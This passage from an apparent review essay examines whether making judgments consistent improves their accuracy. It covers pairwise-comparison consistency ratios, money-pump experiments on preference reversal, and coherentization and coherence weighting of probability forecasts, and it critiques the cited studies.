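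Experts do not follow every figure they are shown, however. In *Effects of Item-Level Feedback on the Ratings Provided by Judges*, Peabody (2014) reversed the figures, presenting an item that 90% of borderline candidates would get right as one that 10% would get right. Forty-six certified physicians rated 120 items online. They answered each item, rated it, saw the correct answer and the false figure, and then gave a final rating. Six physicians' final ratings followed the false figures closely, with correlations between 0.65 and 0.94. Peabody says that the rest ignored the figures almost entirely. That seems too strong, because the correlation with the false figures rose by at least 0.1 for 36 of the 46 physicians. But most of these increases were modest, and the average final correlation was only 0.21.

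The judges changed their ratings more on questions they had got wrong, by an average of 6.7 points compared with 5.5 on the others. Someone who doesn't know the answer has little basis for rejecting a false figure. The size of the error probably matters too. Peabody points out that Clauser and colleagues made relatively small changes to their data, whereas the first item in the physicians' exercise showed a figure of 7 instead of 93, which may have made them suspicious from the start. The exercise had no control group with accurate figures, so it is unclear how far the same physicians would have followed good data.

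In practice, small errors in the data are more worrying than large ones because nobody notices them. If an exam board's data come from an unusually weak group of candidates, the judges will probably adjust their answers to fit the data and so agree more closely with one another.

### Comparing options in pairs

The mathematician Thomas Saaty developed the analytic hierarchy process, a popular method for ranking options. The user compares two options at a time, saying how many times better, more important or larger one is than the other, usually on a scale from 1 to 9. The method turns these answers into a set of weights. Cavallo, Ishizaka and colleagues give the rule for full consistency in *Comparing inconsistency of Pairwise Comparison Matrices depending on entries*: the comparison of the first option with the third must equal the first-to-second comparison multiplied by the second-to-third.

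The consistency ratio measures how far a set of answers departs from this rule. It is calculated from the largest eigenvalue of the table of comparisons, λ, which equals the number of options, n, when the answers are fully consistent and is larger otherwise. The consistency index is (λ − n)/(n − 1), and the consistency ratio is this index divided by its average for random answers, which is 0.58 for three options. By convention, a ratio below 10% is acceptable. With three options, λ = 1 + t^(1/3) + t^(−1/3), where t is the direct comparison divided by the one that the other two answers imply.

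Suppose three people compare how far three British cities are from Portsmouth, on the south coast of England. In a straight line, Southampton is roughly 25 km away, London 100 km and Edinburgh 600 km.

| Assessor | London ÷ Southampton | Edinburgh ÷ London | Edinburgh ÷ Southampton | Consistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent but wrong | 3 | 3 | 9 | 0% |
| Careless | 3 | 3 | 3 | 12% |
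| Knows the distances | 4 | 6 | 9 | 9% |

The first assessor gets a perfect score of 0% with three wrong answers. The second fails, because their first two answers imply that Edinburgh is nine times as far away as Southampton. The third knows the distances but can't express them, because the true ratio for the last pair is 24 and the scale stops at 9. This person only just passes, and could improve their score to 0% by giving the first assessor's answers.

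### Do people prefer their corrected answers?

Preferences often can't be checked against an outside truth, so researchers ask people which ranking describes them best. In *Are inconsistent decisions better?* (Linares, 2009), 18 graduate students ranked cars by pairwise comparison, and an algorithm removed the inconsistencies and produced a new ranking. According to Cavallo and colleagues, most of the students said the new ranking did not represent their preferences better. Linares concludes that removing contradictions may not be worth the effort.

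An algorithm can detect a contradiction among three answers, but it can't determine which one the person would change. Saaty originally proposed letting the person decide. Antoniades and Ishizaka (2014), in *Experimental Evaluation of the Effectiveness of an Interactive Inconsistency Correction*, tried this with 31 participants. When someone's consistency ratio was 10% or more, the experimenters pointed out the most inconsistent comparison and asked whether they wanted to revise it. This continued until the ratio fell below 10% or the person declined all further changes. Each participant then chose the best of three rankings without knowing where they came from. The rankings were based on the original comparisons, the person's own revisions, and an automatic correction.

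In one problem, participants compared five ways of travelling from Portsmouth to Gatwick airport. Twenty-two people revised their answers and became more consistent, but they split almost evenly when choosing among their original ranking, their revised ranking and an automatic one. In the other problem, participants compared the distances of five cities from Portsmouth, so their rankings could be checked against a map. The original ranking was closest to the truth for 20 of the 31 participants, the revised ranking for nine and the automatic one for two. Antoniades and Ishizaka conclude that the effort to reduce inconsistency is not justified.

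The figures do not support so firm a conclusion. Thirteen participants made no corrections in the distance problem, either because their answers were already consistent enough or because they declined, so their original and revised rankings were identical. If all 13 ties were counted for the original ranking, the count among the 18 people who did revise was seven for the original, nine for their own revisions and two for the automatic correction. That would be very little evidence for prompting people to revise, and none against it. The automatic correction looks poor whether or not the ties are included.

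The conference paper also contains unfinished edits that leave old and new figures side by side. In the distance problem, people who revised their answers preferred the revised ranking to the original by 13 to 5 in one version and by 12 to 4 in the other. The first result falls just short of statistical significance and the second just reaches it, and the paper includes both conclusions. In both versions, most people preferred their revised ranking, though it was not clearly more accurate.

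People's approval is weak evidence because they tend to move towards whatever result a method produces. Cavallo and colleagues describe a 1990 study by Keeney and colleagues in which 80% of participants changed their initial ranking after working through a formal method, mostly towards the ranking it produced. The participants may have discovered what they really wanted, or they may have deferred to the calculation, as some of the exam judges deferred to false data. Questionnaires cannot easily tell these explanations apart, which is one reason researchers run money-pump experiments, where contradictory preferences cost people money.

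### When removing contradictions brings answers closer to the truth

There is a good argument for correction, but it depends on the kind of error. In a 1997 simulation, Finan and Hurley found that correcting inconsistent comparisons helps when the errors in them are random and unbiased. The reason is that the other answers contain independent information about each comparison. With three options, the usual way of making the answers consistent replaces each comparison with a weighted average, taken on a logarithmic scale:

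corrected answer = (2 × direct answer + answer implied by the other two) / 3

If the three answers have independent errors of equal variance, correcting an answer reduces its variance to (4 + 1 + 1)/9, or two thirds, of the original, so the typical error shrinks by about 18%. The improvement comes from better reporting, since nobody has learned anything new about the options.

The gain from averaging disappears when the errors have a common cause. Someone who believes that Edinburgh is half as far away as it really is will underestimate its distance by the same factor in both comparisons that involve it. The answers are then consistent, so the check doesn't detect the error and averaging doesn't reduce it.

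A separate correction may remove little random error, because the analytic hierarchy process already averages the answers. It turns the careless assessor's answers of 3, 3 and 3 into weights whose ratios are about 2.1, 2.1 and 4.3, which are fully consistent. So the "uncorrected" rankings in the experiments with cars and cities had already lost much of their random error, which may be why further correction improved them so little.

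Averaging can also help with probabilities. *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996) compared direct estimates with estimates that the researchers calculated from conditional probabilities. Instead of asking for the chance of A, one can ask for the chance of B, the chance of A if B happens and the chance of A if it doesn't, and combine them:

P(A) = P(B) · P(A if B) + P(not B) · P(A if not B)

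The calculated estimates were more reliable and scored better for accuracy on a quadratic scoring rule, of which the Brier score is one example. The combination seems to work by reducing random errors and overly extreme answers. That fits the argument from the simulation, but here the improvement came from the formula, and nobody asked the participants to resolve a contradiction.

### Teaching analysts to combine evidence

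Teaching people how to work out the answer can also remove contradictions. In *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts* (Mandel, 2015), 43 trainee analysts at a Canadian military school solved eight problems before a short tutorial and eight after it. In a typical problem, a person is equally likely to belong to group A or group B before anything else is known. The person then turns out to have an attribute shared by 42% of group A and 2% of group B. The analysts had to estimate the probability that the person belongs to A and the probability that the person belongs to B.

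Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability given new evidence, gives 0.42/(0.42 + 0.02), or about 95%, for group A and 5% for group B. A common mistake is to answer with the figures in the question, 42% and 2%, which add up to only 44%. The tutorial taught the analysts to imagine a specific number of people, divide them into groups with a tree diagram, and count the relevant ones. It also taught them that the two answers must sum to 100%.

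After the tutorial, the average sum rose from 0.91 to 0.99. On problems where repeating the figures gives a sum that is too low, it rose from 0.83 to 0.95. On the other problems it was already close to 1 and hardly changed, so the analysts had not simply learned to give larger numbers. The share of analysts who chose the group they had given the higher probability on all eight problems also rose, from 53% to 83%.

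Mandel also checked whether analysts were passing by answering 50% and 50%, which sums to 100% whatever the problem. Three analysts did this on at least five of the eight problems before the tutorial, and none did afterwards. Excluding those three made almost no difference to the results.

"Accuracy" in this experiment means closeness to the answers that Bayes' theorem gives. Mandel measured it in two ways. One measure averages the errors across the two groups, letting overestimates and underestimates cancel. Because the correct answers for the two groups always sum to 100%, this average depends only on how far the analyst's own sum departs from 100%, so it cannot count as evidence separate from consistency. Someone who answers 60% and 40% when the correct figures are 95% and 5% has an average error of zero, though each answer is wrong by 35 points. The other measure ignores the direction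 of the error and so avoids this problem. Accuracy on that measure also improved, most of all on the judgments that had been furthest off.

The analysts had thus learned how to combine evidence that someone else supplies as exact figures. It is unknown how long the skill lasted, because the second test followed immediately, though in earlier research that Mandel cites, people who learned similar diagrams did as well five weeks to three months later as they had right after the lesson. The second test also used the same figures in a different order, with different attributes, and there was no control group, so practice may explain part of the gain. The problems tested calculation and not knowledge of the world, and Mandel says it is unclear how far such training will improve intelligence analysis, where few assessments rest on exact figures.

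In an earlier experiment, a smaller, cruder prompt also made answers more coherent. Williams and Mandel (2007), in *Do Evaluation Frames Improve the Quality of Conditional Probability Judgment?*, showed 40 students sets of patient records and asked how likely an illness was. Half of them read questions that named both possibilities, such as how likely the illness was "to be present rather than absent". Their answers for the two possibilities, which should sum to 100%, summed to 96% on average, compared with 89% for students whose questions named only one. Their average error was also lower, but in this experiment it measured the same thing as coherence.

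The longer question mostly made people give higher probabilities. That helped when the true probability was high, because people underestimated those cases. When the true probability was 0% or 20%, the longer question seemed to make the answers slightly worse, though the difference was not statistically significant. Using it to estimate rare dangers might therefore produce answers that are more coherent but less accurate.

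In *Improving the Consistency of Conditional Probability Assessments for Forecasting and Decision Making*, Moskowitz and Sarin (1983) found that people often broke the rules of probability when they judged how likely one event was given another. A table that set out the probability of each combination of events significantly reduced the number of inconsistent answers.

### The experiment that is still missing

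The most direct test would be to tell forecasters that their probabilities for real future events contradict each other, let them revise, and score both versions once the outcomes are known. Few researchers, if any, seem to have done this. Work with intelligence analysts has instead focused on corrections that a statistician makes afterwards, such as coherentization, which *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* describes as promising.

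Such a test would need a control group that also reconsiders its forecasts but isn't told about any contradictions. People may improve an estimate just by thinking about the question again, and if researchers compared the revised forecasts only with the original ones, they would wrongly attribute that gain to the consistency check.

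## Do people change their preferences or only their answers when contradictions cost money?

The exam judges and students in the experiments above lost nothing when they contradicted themselves. In money-pump experiments, people lose money when they contradict themselves, and they soon stop doing it. They mostly change the prices they state, while their choices stay much the same. Researchers disagree about whether the new prices are closer to what people really want.

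### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

These experiments usually offer two bets that are worth about the same on average. The safe bet has a high chance of a modest prize, and the long shot has a low chance of a large one. Many people choose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot. Lichtenstein and Slovic first reported this pattern, which psychologists call preference reversal, in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971). They thought that people setting a price, unlike people choosing between bets, start from the amount to win and don't lower it enough to allow for the odds, which inflates the price of a long shot.

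Careless slips can't easily explain the contradictions, because most go in the same direction. *Preference Reversal* (Braga, 2003) reports that in the experiment with real payoffs, people chose the safe bet but priced the long shot higher in 32% of all responses, and showed the opposite contradiction in only 5%.

Sarah Lichtenstein interviewed one student who had chosen the safe bet all three times he was asked. The bets paid in points:

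| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average value | Student's price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long shot | 11/36 to win 1,600 | 25/36 to lose 150 | 385 | 550 |
| Safe bet | 35/36 to win 400 | 1/36 to lose 100 | 386 | 400 |

She then took him through a money pump, a cycle of trades that he accepted one by one:

1. He pays 550 points for the long shot.
2. He swaps it for the safe bet, which he prefers.
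3. He sells the safe bet for 401 points, one more than his own price.

He ends up with no bet, as he started, but 149 points poorer. The experimenter could repeat the cycle indefinitely. He could stop these losses by cutting his price for the long shot, raising his price for the safe bet or switching his choice, and any of these would work as well as the others, whatever he actually wants.

In the Lichtenstein and Slovic transcript, the man couldn't price the safe bet above 400, because that was the most it could pay, and he said he wouldn't be happier playing the long shot. Lichtenstein told him that he would then have to cut his price for the long shot from 550 to 399 at most. He replied that this would be "just to make myself look rational", because he wouldn't part with the bet for so little.

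### What people learn from losing money

Chu and Chu (1990) ran real money pumps on 83 people. Each person chose between two bets and gave a fair price for each. Anyone whose answers conflicted went through a cycle of trades that lost them money, then faced the same pair again until their answers no longer conflicted. Braga reports that 29 people contradicted themselves on the first pair and needed an average of 1.7 cycles to stop. Only five of the 29 contradicted themselves again on a second pair of bets, and none did on a third.

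The other 54 people provide a rough comparison. Eleven of them contradicted themselves on the second pair, and one of those 11 did so again on the third. The remaining 43 reached the third pair without losing money, and six of them contradicted themselves there, compared with one of the 40 people who had lost money earlier. These numbers are small, but all 40 had already shown that they were prone to the mistake.

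An earlier experiment by Joyce Berg and colleagues (1985) had a proper control group. People judged six pairs of bets twice. Among those who went through the money pump in between, the average number of contradictions per person fell from 2.42 to 1.60. Among those who didn't, it fell only from 1.89 to 1.68, so practice alone explains little of the improvement.

Chu and Chu's participants never had a chance to play the bets, so it made no difference to them which bet they liked. They could have avoided every loss by giving both bets the same price. The results show that people can learn to avoid a money pump, but not that the participants learned anything about their own preferences.

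*Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007) summarises two later experiments on which answers people change. In one, Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003) found that what people had learned carried over to hypothetical choices about experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear, where nobody could lose money. Contradictions became rarer because people lowered their prices for the long shots while keeping their choices the same.

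There is some evidence that the price was the right answer to change. Suppose someone chooses a safe bet over a long shot but prices the long shot at $5 and the safe bet at $3. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990) offered such people a choice between each bet and an amount in between, say $4. In 84% of 620 cases, people took the money over the long shot, although they had just priced the long shot above that amount. Only 10% of cases were truly circular, with the person preferring the safe bet to the long shot, the long shot to the money, and the money to the safe bet. Someone who cuts an inflated price is therefore usually bringing it into line with their other choices. If those choices reflect what the person wants, the lower price is a more accurate report, but Tversky and colleagues claimed only that the prices were too high compared with the choices.

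Cherry and Shogren (2007) found that explaining the money pump with made-up examples, without real losses, also reduced contradictions. But both the real and made-up versions tended to lower the prices people put on unlikely prizes outside the original task, where they had no second answer to contradict. If people overprice long shots in general, they may have learned a useful lesson and applied it widely. They may instead have picked up a general habit of bidding low, much as calibration feedback made students less confident on easy slides as well as hard ones.

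### Discovering a preference or following a cue

The economist Charles Plott's discovered preference hypothesis (1996) holds that people have stable preferences but need practice and feedback before they can act on them. On this view, contradictions come from inexperience. Plott relied partly on an experiment by Cox and Grether (1996), in which people sold bets in five rounds of auctions. Among those who chose the safe bet, the share who priced the long shot higher fell from 75% to 28%. Among those who chose the long shot, 33% now priced the safe bet higher, so the remaining contradictions looked more like random error.

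Inexperienced people usually demand much more to sell a thing than they would pay to buy it. In *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?*, List (2011) gave people market experience in a field experiment to test whether the experience itself reduces this gap, and found that it can eliminate it.

Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, in *Do anomalies disappear in repeated markets?* (2003), set out a rival explanation, which they call shaping. People who have no exact price in mind may move towards the market price, even though other people's tastes tell them nothing about their own. In one of Cox and Grether's auctions, the person with the lowest asking price sold the bet and received the second-lowest price, so the announced price was always near the bottom of the range. Suppose five people ask these amounts:

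| Bet | Asking prices | Average | Announced price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long shot | £2.00, £2.50, £5.00, £7.00, £9.00 | £5.10 | £2.50 |
| Safe bet | £2.60, £2.80, £3.00, £3.20, £3.40 | £3.00 | £2.80 |

If all five gradually move to the announced prices, they end up pricing the long shot below the safe bet. Those who would choose the safe bet then stop contradicting themselves without having learned anything about what they like. In Cox and Grether's data, asking prices tended to follow earlier market prices.

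Loomes and colleagues removed this bias in a 2007 experiment by using the middle price. They had 175 people buy and sell a 19% chance of £18 and an 81% chance of £4 over six rounds. The average gap between selling and buying prices for the 19% chance shrank from £1.46 to £0.53, but preference reversals hardly changed. With selling prices, the usual kind fell from 49 people to 42, while the opposite kind rose from 10 to 19. With buying prices, the usual kind rose from 39 to 41.

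The two results may differ because the auction corrects only one kind of mistake. Someone who asks too much out of a habit of haggling misses a profitable sale and can see why. But someone who overprices a long shot because the prize is large may already understand the auction, and they can't tell from the market price that their two answers conflict.

Participants in that experiment didn't play the bets until the end, so they never experienced repeated losses on the long shot. In two experiments reported in *Market experience eliminates some anomalies--and creates new ones*, Braga, Humphrey and Starmer (2009) found strong evidence that people cut their bids after bad results, but little sign that they follow market prices. A little market experience eliminated the usual preference reversal. With more experience, people began to make the opposite mistake, choosing the long shot but pricing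 the safe bet higher.

This is a serious problem for the idea that markets uncover stable preferences, because people who had found theirs should have stopped adjusting once their answers agreed. A reaction to losses explains the continued adjustment better. A bet with a 19% chance of winning loses about four times in five, so someone who lowers their price after every loss will soon lower it too far. The finding also counts against shaping in its original form, which is about market prices, but it fits the broader idea that feedback moves answers towards whatever cue it contains. If the experiment had ended earlier, it would have shown only an improvement in consistency.

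People may not have a single preference to discover. *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?* (Loomes and Pogrebna, 2017) found regular patterns in both people's choices and their valuations, but choosing and valuing seem to draw on different ways of thinking. If so, forcing choices and valuations to agree would mean deciding which way of thinking should prevail.

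### Orderly prices built on an arbitrary number

Answers can also be consistent from the start and still be arbitrary. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), asked 55 business students whether they would buy various products for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay, knowing they might really have to buy. Those with numbers in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Although an irrelevant number had strongly influenced the prices, the students ranked the products sensibly, with more than 95% valuing the keyboard above a cordless trackball.

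The same thing happened in another experiment, where people could sample what they were pricing. After hearing an unpleasant noise, 132 people were split into three groups. One considered whether they would listen again for 10 cents, another considered 50 cents, and the third saw no figure. Everyone then stated the lowest payment they would accept for noises of different lengths. The 10-cent group asked for 40 cents on average and the 50-cent group for 60 cents, and the difference did not shrink significantly over nine trials. All the groups asked for more when the noise was longer.

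The procedure even included a consistency check. After each person stated a price, a computer prompted them to say whether they would listen for five cents less and for five cents more, and to reconsider if these replies didn't fit the price. The check made each price agree with the person's other replies, but it could not remove the influence of the first figure, which affected all the replies together.

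Trading did not remove the influence of the experimenters' arbitrary starting number either. When groups of six to eight people bid against one another to be paid for listening to the noise, bids within each group moved closer together, but bids in the groups that had started from a high number stayed far above those in the other groups.

One version of the experiment directly tested whether such a number changes preferences or only prices. Ninety students used the first three digits of their social security number as a price for hearing a longer noise. Those with higher numbers then demanded $5.76 on average, compared with $3.55 for those with lower numbers. All of them then ranked the noise among other annoyances, such as missing a bus or having a blood test. Their social security numbers had no detectable effect on this ranking, which served as a held-out check. The two groups priced the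 noise differently but seem to have disliked it about equally.

The size of these effects is uncertain. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2013) report new evidence that some results of this kind may not be robust, and argue that a few independent replications make a striking finding much more believable.

### When the answers are about facts

A money pump also works on probabilities. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and a 60% chance of no rain, and will buy bets at those odds. The forecaster pays 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't, spending $1.20 to collect $1. The certain loss can measure the forecaster's inconsistency, but it provides no information about the weather. Changing the answers to 50% and 50%, 60% and 40%, or 10% and 90% would prevent the loss equally well.

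For factual questions, however, we can find out which correction was best. If it rains, the Brier scores for those three pairs of answers are 0.25, 0.16 and 0.81, and scores over many days show whether the forecaster's corrections tend to help. Researchers have no such record for the student who priced a long shot at 550 points. They can compare his price with his other choices, or ask whether he accepts the new price, but they can't look up what the bet was worth to him.

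Market prices can also be informative when the question is factual. If other traders have studied the weather maps, a forecaster who moves towards their prices may become more accurate. Prices in the noise auctions contained no such information, because each person already knew how unpleasant the noise was.

People could also carry the habit of lowering every price over to forecasting. A forecaster who loses money by overrating a few unlikely events may start giving lower probabilities to all unlikely events, including those they already underrated. Scoring the forecaster on held-out questions would reveal this.

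## When is coherence a sign of knowledge?

The best argument for coherence is a theorem by the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti. He showed that if someone's probabilities break the rules of probability, some coherent set would get a better total Brier score whatever happens. Predd and colleagues proved the same for every continuous proper scoring rule. No feedback experiment provides such a guarantee. But the guarantee applies only to switching to that particular coherent set. It doesn't show that coherent people know more than incoherent ones, which depends on how they became coherent.

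### A correction that always improves the total score

Suppose an assessor gives A a 60% chance and not-A a 60% chance. Exactly one is true, so the squared errors are 0.4² and 0.6², which sum to 0.52. The nearest coherent answers, 50% and 50%, have squared errors that sum to 0.50 whether A is true or false.

We can see why this works by plotting the two answers as a point on a square, with the probability of A along the bottom and the probability of not-A up the side. All coherent pairs lie on the diagonal between the corner where A is certain and the corner where not-A is certain, and the truth is at one of those corners. The assessor's point lies off the diagonal, and the nearest point on the diagonal is closer to both corners. By Pythagoras' theorem, moving to that point reduces the summed squared error by the square of the distance moved, which is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02.

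With more statements, the gain can be larger. In *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, Hess and Levine (2024) state the theorem in a form that gives a minimum gain. The total score improves by at least the amount of incoherence removed. Predd and colleagues use an example in which one event includes another. Suppose someone gives a 95% chance to rain on Saturday morning but only 55% to rain at any time on Saturday. The nearest coherent answer is 75% for both, and the incoherence removed is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08.

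| What happens | Squared error at 95% and 55% | Squared error at 75% and 75% | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain in the morning | 0.205 | 0.125 | 0.08 |
| Rain only later | 1.105 | 0.625 | 0.48 |
| No rain | 1.205 | 1.125 | 0.08 |

The nearest coherent set of answers depends on the scoring rule. For answers of 90% for A and 30% for not-A, it is 80% and 20% under the Brier score. Hess and Levine's formula gives about 82% and 18% under the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) extends the guarantee, under certain conditions, to scores that aren't a sum of separate penalties for each event.

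The guarantee applies only to the total. Suppose A is true, and the probabilities given for A and not-A both move from 60% to 50%. The squared error for A rises from 0.16 to 0.25, but the total falls because the squared error for not-A drops by slightly more, from 0.36 to 0.25. Someone who needs only the probability of A may therefore be worse off.

Other ways of becoming coherent carry no guarantee at all. The assessor could keep 60% for A and cut not-A to 40%:

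| Answers for A and not-A | Squared error if A is true | Squared error if A is false |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 60% | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 50% and 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 60% and 40% | 0.32 | 0.72 |

The last pair is a good bet if the assessor has a reason to favour A, but otherwise it could just as easily make the score worse. People who revise their own contradictory answers can settle on any coherent set, so the theorem does not guarantee that consistency feedback will make them more accurate.

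The correction also cannot help someone who is coherent and wrong. Predd and colleagues proved that no other set of answers scores better than a coherent set in every possible case. The assessor who consistently believed that Sydney is the capital of Australia therefore keeps a Brier score of 0.86 until some evidence arrives. The better-informed assessor, who broke the rules three times, can improve without any evidence, but only from 0.048 to 0.045, so nearly all the difference between the two comes from knowledge.

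### Correcting analysts' answers, and random ones

Coherentization can still make a large difference when people's answers are very incoherent. David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami tested it on 50 British intelligence analysts in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*. The analysts read about a detained man from a fictional region with four tribes. They learned each tribe's size and how common 12 characteristics were in it, then estimated the probability that the man belonged to each tribe.

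The four probabilities should have summed to 100%, but their sum averaged 154% among analysts who worked in their own way. It averaged 177% among those who had just learned Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a standard intelligence technique for weighing rival explanations, and used it on the task. The correction usually subtracts the same amount from each answer. For example, it turns 20%, 30%, 40% and 30% into 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%.

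The researchers compared the answers with those that Bayes' theorem gives if the characteristics are independent within each tribe: 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%. The mean absolute error, which is the average gap between an answer and the correct figure, was 0.23 for the original answers and 0.15 after coherentization. It fell to 0.09 when the researchers averaged the coherentized answers of all 50 analysts. Together, the two steps reduced the error by 61%, of which coherentization contributed 35 percentage points and averaging the other 26.

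Neither step requires much knowledge from the analysts. When the researchers ran the same correction on random numbers, the error fell from 0.33 to 0.21, about the same proportion as for the analysts. Averaging also reduced the error of random answers by a similar amount. Someone who knew nothing and gave each tribe 25% would have an average error of only 0.135, and the typical analyst did no better than that even after correction. Shuffling each analyst's own probabilities among the four tribes raised the error by only about 0.03. Most of the benefit of coherentization came from lowering the analysts' probabilities, which added up to far too much.

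However, the average of all 50 analysts was more accurate than assigning 25% to each tribe, so the group had some information about which tribes were likelier. The average also ranked the tribes more accurately as the group grew, which did not happen with random numbers. The correction and the averaging improved how this information was reported and made it easier to use, but did not add to it.

### Are coherent people more accurate?

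A different question is whether people who are coherent without correction tend to be more accurate. In *How generalizable is good judgment?*, Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017) compared superforecasters, the most accurate 2% of participants in each year of the IARPA tournaments, with regular forecasters from the same tournaments and with undergraduates. In one survey, 67 superforecasters, 90 regular forecasters and 186 undergraduates attempted five problems that required Bayes' theorem.

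One problem concerned a woman with a positive mammogram. Before the test, her chance of having breast cancer was 1%. The test is positive for 80% of women with cancer and 9.6% of women without it, so the result raises her chance to only about 8%. Forty per cent of the superforecasters got this right, compared with 18% of the regular forecasters and 11% of the undergraduates. The superforecasters also did clearly better on the other four problems.

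This shows that very accurate forecasters tend to be good with the rules of probability. But superforecasters who got a problem wrong were usually just as far off as other people who got it wrong, so the group did better because more of its members knew the rule or thought to apply it. The problems also supplied all the necessary figures, and they did not test whether the superforecasters' own forecasts about world events contradicted one another.

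Something else could explain both coherence and accuracy. All the superforecasters had degrees, while none of the undergraduates did, and superforecasters scored higher on intelligence tests than the average forecaster. They had also worked in teams that shared information, while the regular forecasters had worked alone. Mellers and colleagues cite a study of college students in which intelligence correlated 0.28 with coherence and 0.17 with accuracy. These correlations are too weak to explain the whole link between coherence and accuracy, but they make it hard to say how much coherence itself contributes.

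Earlier studies mostly found little or no relationship between coherence and calibration. George Wright and colleagues found no significant correlation in 1988 or 1994. They had good reason to expect one. Someone who always gives 60% to a statement and 60% to its denial cannot be well calibrated, because exactly half of all those statements will be true. But coherent judgements can still be poorly calibrated. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009), in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, compare them to a metre rule that is only 99 cm long, which gives the same wrong measurement every time, and conclude that making people more coherent will not necessarily improve their calibration.

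Collins and colleagues reply that these studies had too few participants to detect a relationship. The 1988 study seems to have had 36 students, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.45. The same chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2 would require almost 200 people. Collins and colleagues also object that the studies' measures of coherence let violations in opposite directions cancel out, so a person whose probabilities summed to 120% on one question and 80% on the next could look perfectly coherent.

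These are good reasons not to treat the early results as proof that the two are unrelated, but they don't show that the two are related. The reply is also about accuracy in general, while Wright and colleagues measured calibration. Better evidence comes from studies in which researchers use people's coherence to decide how much to trust their answers.

### Giving coherent people more weight

Coherence weighting is a way of combining many people's probabilities that gives more influence to those who contradict themselves less. One common formula is:

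weight = e^(−β × incoherence)

Here incoherence is the distance between a person's answers and the nearest coherent set, and β controls how severely it is penalized. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami set β to 5 in the tribe experiment. An analyst who gave each of the four tribes 50% would have an incoherence of 0.5 and get about 8% of the weight of a perfectly coherent colleague. The method requires two or more logically related answers from each person, but no record of past accuracy.

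*Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (Karvetski, Olson and colleagues, 2013) adjusted each person's answers to make them coherent, then gave more weight to people whose original answers were more coherent. The combined forecasts were up to 30% more accurate than a simple average of the original answers. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2011) used a similar method on nearly half a million estimates about the 2008 US presidential election from about 16,000 people. Its weighted forecasts were significantly better than those made coherent without weighting.

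The 30% combines the effects of the correction and the weighting. To isolate the weighting, Collins and colleagues reanalysed the same data, making everyone's answers coherent before comparing weighted with unweighted averages. Weighting alone reduced the average error by up to 21%. Since both averages used corrected answers, this is good evidence that the more coherent people knew more on these questions.

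But part of the 21% may come from Collins and colleagues' use of mean absolute error, which is not a proper scoring rule. Someone who is 60% sure of a statement expects an absolute error of 0.48 from saying 60% but only 0.40 from saying 100%, so the measure favours extreme answers. Giving coherent people much more weight also favours extreme answers, because people who say 0% and 100% are often perfectly coherent. Karvetski and colleagues used the Brier score, which doesn't have this flaw, so the improvement is unlikely to be entirely an artefact.

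The method does not always work. In the tribe experiment, weighting analysts by coherence did slightly worse than giving them equal weight.

### Two routes from coherence to accuracy

Collins and colleagues propose two reasons why coherence can accompany accuracy. In what they call the causal route, people get the right answer by obeying the rules of probability. In the diagnostic route, people are coherent because they already know the answer, so their coherence is only a sign of their knowledge.

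Their example of the causal route is a task in which 2,858 people learned some figures about two species of turtle on a fictional island, such as how common each species was and how often it carried a certain gene. They then worked out the missing probabilities. Anyone who applied Bayes' theorem correctly would be both coherent and accurate, and coherence weighting reduced the average error by up to 38%. This large effect is weak evidence of knowledge of the world because in this task, as in the tribe problem, the rules that define coherence also determine the right answers.

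The diagnostic route appears in the experiments by Karvetski and colleagues, in which 58 psychology students judged statements on 60 general-knowledge topics. One set asked for the probability that:

- Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon
- Buzz Aldrin was the first man on the moon
- it was one or the other
- it was not Armstrong

The probabilities for Armstrong and Aldrin should add up to the probability for "one or the other". A student who knows the answer gives 100% to Armstrong, 0% to Aldrin and 100% to "one or the other". These answers add up even if the student has never heard of the rule, because correct answers can't contradict each other. A student who is guessing has to remember the earlier answers and do the arithmetic to stay coherent.

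The two routes can work together. Someone who is certain that Armstrong was the first person to walk on the moon can use the rules to work out that Aldrin wasn't. A real forecast usually requires both facts and a way of combining them.

### Related questions asked together and apart

If coherence is a cue to knowledge, it should be a better cue when it is hard to achieve without knowledge. Karvetski and colleagues' two experiments let us check this. In one, 28 students judged the four statements on a topic one after another. In the other, 30 students judged one statement from each of the 60 topics before returning to any topic, so dozens of other questions separated related ones.

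Collins and colleagues drew thousands of simulated groups from these students and counted how often a coherence-weighted average was more accurate than an unweighted one:

| | Related questions asked apart | Related questions asked together |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting helped in groups of two | more than 82% of the time | more than 59% of the time |
| Group size at which weighting helped every time | 11 | 27 |

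Students who knew the answers could be coherent in either experiment. Asking the questions together mainly helped those who didn't know, because they could see how the statements were related and make their numbers consistent. A student who has no idea can say 70% for Armstrong, 20% for Aldrin and 90% for either. Spacing the questions out makes this harder, so a larger share of the students who are still coherent know the answers.

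These percentages are less certain than they look, because the simulated groups, which had up to 100 members, were all resampled from the same 28 or 30 students. The percentages show how reliably weighting works among those students, but a different sample of students could give different figures.

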